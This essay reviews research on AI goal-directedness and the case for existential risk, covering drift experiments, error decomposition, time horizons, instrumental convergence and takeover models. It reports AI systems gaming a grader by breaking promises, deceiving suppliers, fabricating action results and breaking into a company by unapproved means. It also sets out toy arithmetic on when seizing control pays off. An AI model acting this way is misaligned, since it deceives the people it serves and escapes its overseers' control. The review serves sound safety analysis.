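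The evidence on stated preferences favours a loose form of Yudkowsky's prediction, in which larger models look more like agents with one ranking when asked to choose. The details seem to fit shard theory better, with different preferences active in different situations. Neither result is much evidence about open-ended means or long reach. Mazeika and colleagues did find that larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, but they add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

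### Using the ability a system has

A system that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, included Rohin Shah. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

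GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score).

A model scores 0 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if it is bad at the task.

The tasks involved stacking blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was off by about 10%, so it needed several to be confident. The researchers first asked the model to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated thousands of towers built by a system that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks it thought tallest. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated ones average 18, and the model's own average 17, the model's score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67.

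In other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build the towers as well as plan them, and do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. While a model was building, a fifth of its actions went wrong at random, and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it.

Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most then built worse towers than they could have. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not. Encouraging the model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not eliminate the shortfall.

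Models that scored well on one task tended to score well on the others. The ranking of the models was also similar, except for the Gemini models, in a test where a tower of 15 blocks fell down partway through and the model could either rebuild it or give up. GPT-6 Astra apparently spent hours farming potatoes after a similar setback. A lack of skill doesn't seem to fully explain the scores, since GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a tower on request but no better than other models when it also had to plan what to build.

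These results count against the idea that a system capable of reaching a goal will automatically use its full ability to do so. In 2025, models given a very easy goal and no apparent competing goals often did less than they could. One explanation is that developers had trained them to keep answers short and finish promptly, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge would conflict with measuring a block ten times. In that case, a model might be pursuing several goals at once rather than neglecting its only one. All the tasks also came from one simple setting, and the researchers had to leave out the reasoning models of the time because those models kept making up the results of their own actions. Systems have improved a great deal since then, so the scores are a poor guide to the present, but the method remains useful because it allows for improvements in ability.

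### Keeping to a goal under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal. They put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told each one either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The stocks fell into two groups, one for each goal, so an agent could not serve both. Every quarter the agent received money to invest, along with news and emails that pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to change. An agent told to reduce emissions might read that pension funds were counting on better returns.

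The drift score measures how much the agent's investments change under pressure. If it normally puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its goal, but only 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2.

The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the instructions merely stated that the goal was profit, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the instructions added that profit was their only goal and that they should ignore emissions completely, the drift nearly disappeared. The models that drifted most under the mild instructions included the two more capable ones, and emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness or honesty. Some of the measured drift may therefore have been a model weighing an ambiguous instruction against the wishes of people affected by it, as a considerate employee might.

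In Arike and colleagues' harder test, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to reducing emissions and sell the stocks that no longer fitted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, and in 240 runs it never made investments that counted as drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Models failed more often by keeping unsuitable stocks than by buying them.

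To find out why the models drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the record of the profit phase with filler of the same length. This removed most of the drift, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. They then replaced the agent's own earlier replies with strings of nonsense. The models that had drifted most tended to perform worst, which may mean they were copying whatever came before. Most of these correlations weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

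If the explanation is right, consistent behavior also may not show that an agent is keeping track of its goal. An agent that bought green stocks for 30 quarters may have remembered its goal each time, or it may have kept buying them because it had bought them before. Its behavior would look the same in both cases until the situation called for something new.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under pressure alone, these showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then had each model take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had mismanaged for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the mismanagement. Versions that reason at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned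 to the goal in their instructions. When models took over from GPT-4o mini in the test with a temporary goal, most bought the right stocks with each quarter's new money but failed to sell the old ones.

In another experiment by Menon and colleagues, models pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers changed their instructed goal to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B had also abandoned its assigned goal when another model's record conflicted with it. Following the record explains both of Qwen3-235B's behaviours, whereas a profit goal that resists change would explain only the first.

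The newer results support people who expect training on long tasks to make behaviour more consistent. They also support the critics of Soares, who think that a system can pursue whatever goal it is given without having one of its own. GPT-5.1 kept to its instructions best, and it switched immediately when they changed. Menon and colleagues point out, however, that agents that easily lose track of a goal are bad at sustaining a long deception, while agents that resist drift may be harder to correct.

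### Errors that point one way and errors that scatter

Drift experiments test whether an agent keeps pursuing its goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines the mistakes an agent makes when it doesn't. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would tend to make the same mistake each time, while the mistakes of a "hot mess" would differ from one attempt to the next and serve no consistent goal.

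They ran each model at least 30 times on every task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how much its results differ between runs. The paper defines *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, if the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, if its mistakes have no common direction.

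Suppose two systems each have to order exactly 100 crates, and we measure error as the average squared difference from 100. The first system orders 102 crates half the time and 104 the rest of the time. The second orders 98 half the time and 104 the rest of the time.

| Orders | Average miss | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 or 104 | +3 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
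| 98 or 104 | +1 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90% |

Both systems are off by two crates half the time and by four the other half, so their errors are the same size. But one always orders too many, so it behaves as if it wanted extra crates, and its warehouse will slowly fill up. The other sometimes orders too few, so its mistakes will partly cancel out.

Hägele and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, programming tasks from SWE-bench, and questions designed to reveal dangerous attitudes, such as a wish to survive. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities. For programming, they recorded which tests a model's code passed. The open-ended safety questions have no correct answer to measure bias against, so they measured only how much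 the answers varied. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently nearly every time.

The clearest finding is that, on all these tasks, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent, although their average scores were about the same.

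In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer mistakes on every group of questions. As size increased, the remaining mistakes became more systematic on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe that last trend as noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As these networks grew, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving steadily towards it.

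When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. An agent that has already sent an email or sold a stock can't average over several attempts, but it may be able to notice a mistake and correct it. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in most of them, perhaps because it let them notice and correct mistakes.

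Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They make an important exception for cases where developers reward the wrong thing. A more capable model will then get closer to exactly what the developers rewarded, and its errors will be mostly bias.

### What scattered errors say about goals

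RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that this sense of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary one. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent because almost all its error is variance, even though it is hardly ever wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as extremely coherent. One of the paper's authors agreed in reply that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

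Another problem is that when a task has only two outcomes, the measure depends only on how often the model fails. Suppose a model fails with probability p, and we count a failure as 1 and a success as 0. The squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the total error is p and the error-incoherence is 1 − p. A model that fails in one run out of ten therefore scores 90%, whether it fails because it gets distracted or because it deliberately cheats whenever it thinks nobody is looking. The programming results consist of pass-or-fail outcomes, one for each test, so comparing long and short attempts with similar average scores is more informative than comparing good models with bad ones.

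We can apply the same arithmetic to the o3 snapshots if we treat every trial as a repeat of one task, where the correct behaviour is to keep the promise. When the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing, the earlier snapshot broke its promise in 40% of trials, an error-incoherence of 60%. The later snapshot broke it in 87%, an error-incoherence of 13%. More training made this failure more frequent and more systematic, as Hägele and colleagues' exception would lead us to expect when the reward is wrong.

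RobertM also thinks the results on model size mostly point the other way, because larger models were equally or more coherent in most of the experiments. An author later replied that this depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that two of the three main settings show incoherence rising with intelligence. But one of those is a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by their impressions, and the other is the imitation of the bowl-shaped problem. As RobertM points out, a small network that misses the bottom of a bowl lacks the ability to reach it and isn't pursuing a different goal. The evidence that larger models are less coherent seems weak, and the author's more modest claim, that size doesn't consistently make errors less scattered, seems about right.

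The finding about length is more robust, though its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions themselves could produce it. Perhaps a short argument can make only one or two of the answers plausible, while a long argument can be found for any of them. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers whichever model was reasoning. This explanation fits multiple-choice questions better than programming. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

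RobertM's other complaint is that the paper more or less assumes away deceptive schemers. The author replied that a schemer consistently works towards an outcome its developers don't want, and so would show up as bias. That seems right, but only for tasks where the schemer acts on its aim. A system that answered science questions honestly while waiting for a better opportunity would make the same scattered errors on them as any other system. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that current models don't bring a single unintended goal to everything they do. They provide much less evidence about goals that appear only in certain situations.

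### Longer tasks

If agents couldn't correct their mistakes, they would almost never finish long tasks. An agent that makes a mistake it can't repair on 1% of its steps completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. To complete the 1,000-step task half the time, it would have to lower that rate to about 0.07%.

METR measures models' progress in this respect by their 50% *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. As Menon and colleagues note, METR researchers found in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. It gave horizons of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered recent models' figures by up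 to a fifth. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

This doesn't refute Hägele and colleagues, who studied the make-up of errors rather than their number, because a model's errors can become rarer and more scattered at the same time. But it does weaken any suggestion that AI systems will be too disorganised to finish long projects. A model that completes 16 hours of skilled work, even if it succeeds only half the time, has to direct hundreds of actions at the same end and recover from many of its own mistakes. On this point the trend supports Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect AI systems to steer more persistently towards an outcome as they get better at long tasks.

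The horizon measures coordinated behaviour within a task that somebody else has chosen. At a 50% success rate, a model still fails half the time. The hours are the time a human expert would need, so a model that works faster may have to stay on course for much less time than the figure suggests. The horizon also doesn't measure how readily a model uses means that its instructions forbid, or whether it pursues any goal once the task is over.

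The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 took place outside the limits of a test, which makes it more troubling than a high score. The agents kept attacking a real company's defences until they got through, using means that no evaluator would have approved. This is evidence of concerted behaviour, as Yudkowsky argued, and also of open-ended means in the same system. It is not yet evidence of long reach, because the agents could have attacked the company just to do well in a cybersecurity test, without wanting anything that would outlast the test.

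## How much goal-directedness the case for existential risk needs

The agents that broke into Hugging Face may have been pursuing only a good test result, but the later steps of the basic case for existential risk depend on systems having a reason to take control of the future.

Taking control of the world would probably be a long project. A system might have to earn money, obtain computers, conceal what it was doing and deal with people who tried to stop it. Its actions would have to be coordinated enough that one month's work didn't undo the last month's. It would have to do things its makers forbid, such as theft or sabotage. And its goals would have to reach far enough in time and scale for control to be worth the effort.

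Nobody knows how much of each property a system needs to be dangerous. A rock has too little goal-directedness to cause a disaster, and a maximiser presumably has plenty. Grace points out that where the danger begins between the two is an empirical question, as is how strongly the various forces push systems in that direction. Showing that a force exists doesn't establish that it will make any system goal-directed enough to be dangerous, or how soon.

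### Why short-range goals are not enough

In Grace's example of a timed chess game, a player who cares only about a game that ends in ten minutes has no use for a year of coaching. Similarly, an AI system has a reason to take over the world only if it cares enough about what happens afterwards.

A toy model with invented numbers makes this more precise. Suppose an agent can earn 1 unit a year by doing its job. Alternatively, it can spend five years trying to take control and earn nothing in that time. It succeeds with probability 10% and then earns 100 units a year. If it fails, it earns nothing more. For an agent that cares about the next N years, where N is more than five, the job is worth N and the attempt is worth

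0.1 × 100 × (N − 5) = 10(N − 5).

An agent that looks five years ahead gets 5 from the job and nothing from trying to take control. One that looks ten years ahead gets 10 from the job and 50 from trying to take control, so it tries. The attempt becomes the better choice once an agent looks more than about five and a half years ahead.

Looking far ahead isn't enough to make takeover worthwhile, though. If the chance of success is only 0.5%, the attempt is worth 0.5(N − 5), which is less than N however far ahead the agent looks. Grace thinks most human goals are like this. For example, she wants some good romance, and controlling the universe would help a little if it took no effort or resources, but it would take so much of both that she finds the idea laughable. She grants that takeover would probably be easier for an AI system, but asks whether it would be so much easier that it becomes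 the best move for most goals.

A reader replied to Grace that time limits will matter less as AI systems get faster, because they will do much more in a year than people can. The toy model supports this. If an attempt to take control lasts a tenth of a year, an agent that cares only about the coming year gets 1 from its job and 10 × 0.9 = 9 from the attempt. A one-year deadline like the one in the vending simulation is therefore safe only if taking control would use up most of the year or would be very unlikely to succeed.

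An AI can also pursue a modest goal indefinitely. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, retell the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them, but can never be fully certain that it counted correctly, so it turns the solar system into equipment for checking. The danger comes from maximising the probability of success with no deadline and no penalty for using resources. Salib and Goldstein add that today's language models don't seem to be maximisers of any kind.

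Grace expects little demand for AI agents with very long-term goals, since people often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years. She concedes that training agents on shorter-term goals might produce longer-term ones anyway.

### What each reason contributes

The three reasons for expecting goal-directed AI support different properties, and each leaves a different premise to fill in.

| Reason | What it establishes if sound | Properties it reaches | Missing premise |
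|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial demand | Developers will build systems that carry out whole objectives | Concerted behaviour within a job; means as open-ended as buyers tolerate; reach as long as the job | Competition rewards systems that ignore limits, or developers can't build the limited systems that buyers want |
| Training | Systems will learn general methods of reaching outcomes, sometimes with targets nobody intended | Concerted behaviour and fairly open-ended means within tasks | Some goal carries over from one task to the next and extends beyond them |
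| Coherence | A system that cares about outcomes has a reason to stop wasting what it values | More concerted behaviour; wider means only if repair removes a limit | The system already has goals with long reach, and it or its makers will repair its preferences |

The reasons can also work together. Suppose a company trains an agent on month-long projects, and the agent comes to care about the company's market share in general, not only its current project. It then notices that it sometimes misleads rivals and sometimes refuses to, and resolves the conflict by always misleading them. Demand would explain the month-long projects, and coherence would explain the change to always misleading rivals. But the agent becomes dangerous at the middle step, when its goal extends beyond its task. Training might produce such a goal, though neither demand nor coherence gives much reason to expect it.

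### Whether markets favour the dangerous kind

Grace's most important objection to step one is that "goal-directed" may change meaning during the argument. Companies want systems that can take an objective and work out how to achieve it, but the next step works only if systems pursue their objectives zealously enough to make most goals deadly. AI Impacts suggests that ordinary horses are plausibly worth far more than horses that zealously optimised for something would be.

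The strongest reply is that buyers' preferences may not determine which kind of AI prevails. Another reader told Grace that an AI aiming to be the best possible investor will make more money than one aiming to behave like a human investor. The first kind could then end up with most of the money, even if most people would rather deal with the second. AI Impacts similarly argues that when there are many AI systems, different parties will give them different goals, and the systems that succeed will become more common. Safer systems may not be cheaper or more profitable.

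How fast this happens depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose two AI-run funds start with equal amounts, and the ruthless one grows by 6% a year while the restrained one grows by 5%. After thirty years, the ruthless fund has 57% of their combined money. If it grows by 10% a year instead, it has 80%. Fines, lawsuits and lost customers could easily cancel the smaller advantage, but they would be less likely to cancel the larger one, especially if the ruthless fund rarely got caught.

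Longer tasks add to the pressure. METR's time horizons suggest that developers are learning to build systems that can manage ever longer projects, and a system that runs a factory for five years has to plan for what happens in year five. Its goals then extend further into the future, at least while it has the job, but this doesn't by itself make it willing to use a wider range of means. A human director can plan five years ahead and still obey the law, and an AI system could do the same. So the reply from competition is strongest where projects are long and breaking rules is rewarded, as might happen in finance or war.

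Grace also tests the basic case by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from those of humanity, and they can do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, they will probably destroy the future, but hardly anybody believes this. Anyone who accepts the original argument has to explain what makes AI different. One answer is that corporations consist of people, and Carlsmith notes that human values guide human organisations in ways that wouldn't apply to a company with no humans in it. An employee can refuse to falsify a safety report or tell a journalist about it. This is a good answer, but it means the danger depends on who does an organisation's work as well as on how strongly the organisation pursues its goals.

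### From "any given system" to "at least some"

The 2022 version of step one is about any given superhuman system, so Drexler's collection of services would be a counterexample even if it included a few general agents. The collection is compatible with the 2024 version, which requires only that some systems are goal-directed.

AI Impacts accordingly changed its commercial argument, and now claims only that *some* goal-directed behaviour is probably worth paying for and that systems without goals can't replace it. It adds that people will probably believe this more often than it is true. A developer who wrongly believes that a job needs an agent will still build one, so such mistakes also support the weaker premise.

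Suppose the world has 500 superhuman systems, and each has an independent 1% chance of being strongly goal-directed. The chance that at least one is strongly goal-directed is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, so the weaker premise is almost certain even though the stronger one is false of nearly every system. But the expected number of strongly goal-directed systems is only five, so the case for existential risk also needs an explanation of how about five systems could overcome all the others and the people who use them.

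Grace gives several reasons to doubt that they could. Their rivals would be people with the best available tools. In 2015, an AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than a human artist, but by late 2022 it would have been hardly faster than an artist with an image generator. Agents might keep some advantages. For example, they can take the final goal into account in every part of their work, and they have no awkward interface between deciding and doing. Grace thinks the second advantage matters mainly for quick, minor tasks, because the moment it takes to pick up a calculator makes little difference to a large scientific project.

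People also tend to compare one AI system with one human, when they should compare it with a society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. We should not expect a single system somewhat smarter than any human to produce better weapons than all those people together.

A defender of the basic case can answer that a minority of goal-directed systems might be enough. AI Impacts says one system could be enough if it became radically more capable than humanity, or if a mind only slightly better than ours could reach some highly destructive technology. A rare kind of system might also become common quickly, since software is easy to copy. These are substantial claims about the speed of progress and the balance between attack and defence. Someone who accepts the stronger premise needs these claims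 less, because goal-directed systems would then do most of the world's thinking.

### A chain of six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report also argues that only some systems need to go wrong, but it assigns a probability to each premise. The first premise concerns systems that plan, have strategic awareness, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, and the last column shows the running product.

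| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
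| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

On Carlsmith's figures, the incentives premise accounts for little of the remaining doubt. If it were certain, the result would rise from 5.1% to 6.4%, and if the first premise were certain as well, to 9.9%. Raising either premise three (that power-seeking is hard to prevent) or premise five (that people couldn't stop it once it began) to 100%, with the other premises unchanged, would give 12.8%. Proving that companies want agents would therefore change the conclusion much less than settling either of those questions.

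Carlsmith doesn't want anyone to rely heavily on these numbers. The premises are imprecise, and splitting an argument into many steps may lower the overall probability, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's chain of premises includes no coherence theorem. His undemanding definition of planning makes the first two premises easier to accept, but it also means that they don't establish long reach. If the argument needs long reach, it has to come in at premises three and four, as one of the problems with a system's objectives.

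Reach also affects premise five. A system with long-term goals may have reason to behave well for years after its release, until seizing power is worth the risk. One that cares only about this week has no reason to wait, so it is more likely to misbehave early and get caught. Carlsmith imagines increasingly serious failures, such as AI systems stealing money or taking over infrastructure, followed by product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. He notes that nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and that ethical objections have largely prevented human cloning.

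These corrections could fail if AI improves too quickly for people to learn from each incident. They could also fail if safe systems cost more or do less, because careless developers would then have an advantage over careful ones. But we can reasonably expect short-range systems to give more warning than patient ones.

### Whether having goals means seeking power

Premises three and four depend heavily on instrumental convergence. In Bostrom's version, certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Several philosophers have disputed that the second claim follows from the first.

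Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he isn't going to try to become one because it would take too much time and probably fail. An argument for catastrophe needs a claim about what an AI system will do, not just about what would be useful for it to have. Saying that a system "will be incentivised" to get resources doesn't make clear which of these is being claimed.

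Gallow then supposes that an ideally rational superintelligence called Sia has desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether any of its n options has a better than 1/n chance of being chosen. He finds that Sia is biased towards options that leave less to chance, options that preserve its current desires, and options that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. For example, if Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, it would be irrational for it to stop and develop advanced technology on the way. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

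Even the bias towards preserving desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the basic case needs an even stronger claim than the one Gallow considers. This claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue things like power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. In this report's terms, his means are limited even when his goals have long reach.

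He makes three objections to Turner's theorems, which show that most ways of assigning values to states favour keeping options open and avoiding being switched off:

- *The conclusion is too weak.* An agent can resist shutdown without wanting to disempower anybody. An agent that wants to save the whales would also like to be in a better position to achieve its goals.
- *The threat may be easy to remove.* Suppose we replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that an agent can never leave, in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. Dreamland contains more options than the outside world, so by Turner's reasoning most agents would choose it. If a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, then counting states was a poor way to predict its behaviour in the first place.
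- *Reshuffled values don't predict real ones.* Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one.

The Dreamland objection shows that counting states depends on how you divide up the world. The last objection is probably the most important. Like Belrose and Pope's reply to a similar counting argument, it makes the answer depend on what training tends to produce.

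Thorstad is optimistic about that. Using an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up its search for a cancer cure, and it refused for the right moral reasons. This shows that a modern system needn't interpret its instructions too literally. But it is weak evidence about what a system will do when it would benefit from breaking a rule, since the models that deceived suppliers in the vending simulation could presumably have explained why that was wrong. Salib and Goldstein add that imitating human text may have given language models vaguely human goals, but later training on problems with checkable answers could make those goals drift.

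*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, and defends part of the original idea. Tarsney defines power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. Suppose one path lets an agent choose between outcomes A and B, and another lets it choose between A, B and C. If its values are random, C is its favourite a third of the time, and in those cases it takes the second path. Otherwise both paths offer its favourite, and we can suppose it tosses a coin. So it chooses the more powerful position with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. If a path widens what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money might, an agent with random values will almost certainly take it.

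Real options usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals we know nothing about. For example, an agent might have to choose between two paths, each leading to one of four outcomes. The first path lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, with the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome gets a good result for certain on the first path and with probability 5/6 on the second. An agent that likes only one outcome gets it with probability 1/3 on the first path and 1/2 on the second. Which path gives more useful power therefore depends on how many of the outcomes the agent likes.

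The prediction becomes more reliable as the power an agent could gain approaches the absolute. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would be well placed to achieve almost any goal. So Tarsney thinks convergence could be informative about systems with a good chance at nearly absolute power, unless their other prospects are already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to try. It would be much less informative about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for such power.

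He also points out that power isn't always taken from someone else. Suppose a group of friends all like the same pizza, but each would give way if another asked for a different one. Each of them can then get any pizza they choose. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't defer to one another. His argument doesn't show that AI systems will compete with us for power.

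Although their papers' titles suggest more disagreement, the three authors all think that facts about rationality alone won't establish that catastrophe is likely, and that the likelihood depends on what AI systems want and what opportunities they have. They differ more about how much worry the remaining uncertainty justifies. Thorstad thinks the present level of concern needs a correspondingly strong argument. Tarsney doubts that precise probabilities matter much, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

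These formal results make coherence relevant to the case again, because Gallow, Turner and Tarsney all study agents that maximise expected utility or something close to it. Tarsney is sceptical of the argument that advanced agents must be like that. If they aren't, a defender of the basic case can still use Carlsmith's informal point that a planner which understands the world will often see that power would help, but the theorems no longer apply directly to such a planner.

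### Catastrophe without a concerted agent

An AI system could cause a disaster without pursuing any goal across situations or over time. A system that scans for missile launches could mistake a flock of birds for an attack and start a nuclear war. This would fit the view of AI failures as industrial accidents, which Hägele and colleagues base on their work on scattered errors. Carlsmith thinks such harm is usually easier to contain than harm from a system that seeks power. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, and a system that doesn't seek power can only do damage with the power it already has. That limit is reassuring unless people have already given the system enough power to cause a catastrophe in one step.

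AI systems could also endanger humanity through conflict. Salib and Goldstein point out that humans themselves endanger humanity because they compete for scarce resources. AI systems with ordinary, moderate goals could compete with us in the same way. Whether the two sides cooperated or fought would depend partly on what each expected the other to do. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting sufficiently capable systems make contracts, own property and bring certain lawsuits, so that both sides have more to gain from peace. Conflict of this kind requires AI systems to have goals, but they don't have to be maximisers.

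In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slower route called gradual disempowerment. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight wars and pass on ideas. If AI systems come to do these things better or more cheaply, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. These losses of human influence could also reinforce one another. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies can give less weight to voters, and the companies can use their wealth to get laws that suit them.

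Grace gives a reason to doubt that power would pass to AI systems. They probably won't receive wages, so the proceeds of their work will go to their human owners. This protects the owners, at least for as long as they understand and control what they own, but it does much less for people whose influence came from their own work. Replacing employees with AI systems would also remove the restraint that seemed to distinguish corporations from AI systems, which was that employees could refuse orders.

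This would become an existential catastrophe only if people failed to reverse the process while they still could. They might fail because each replacement looks sensible by itself, and because any company or country that held back would fall behind. Better evidence that AI systems have no lasting goals of their own would do little to reduce this risk, since the risk requires only that the systems do the work people give them.
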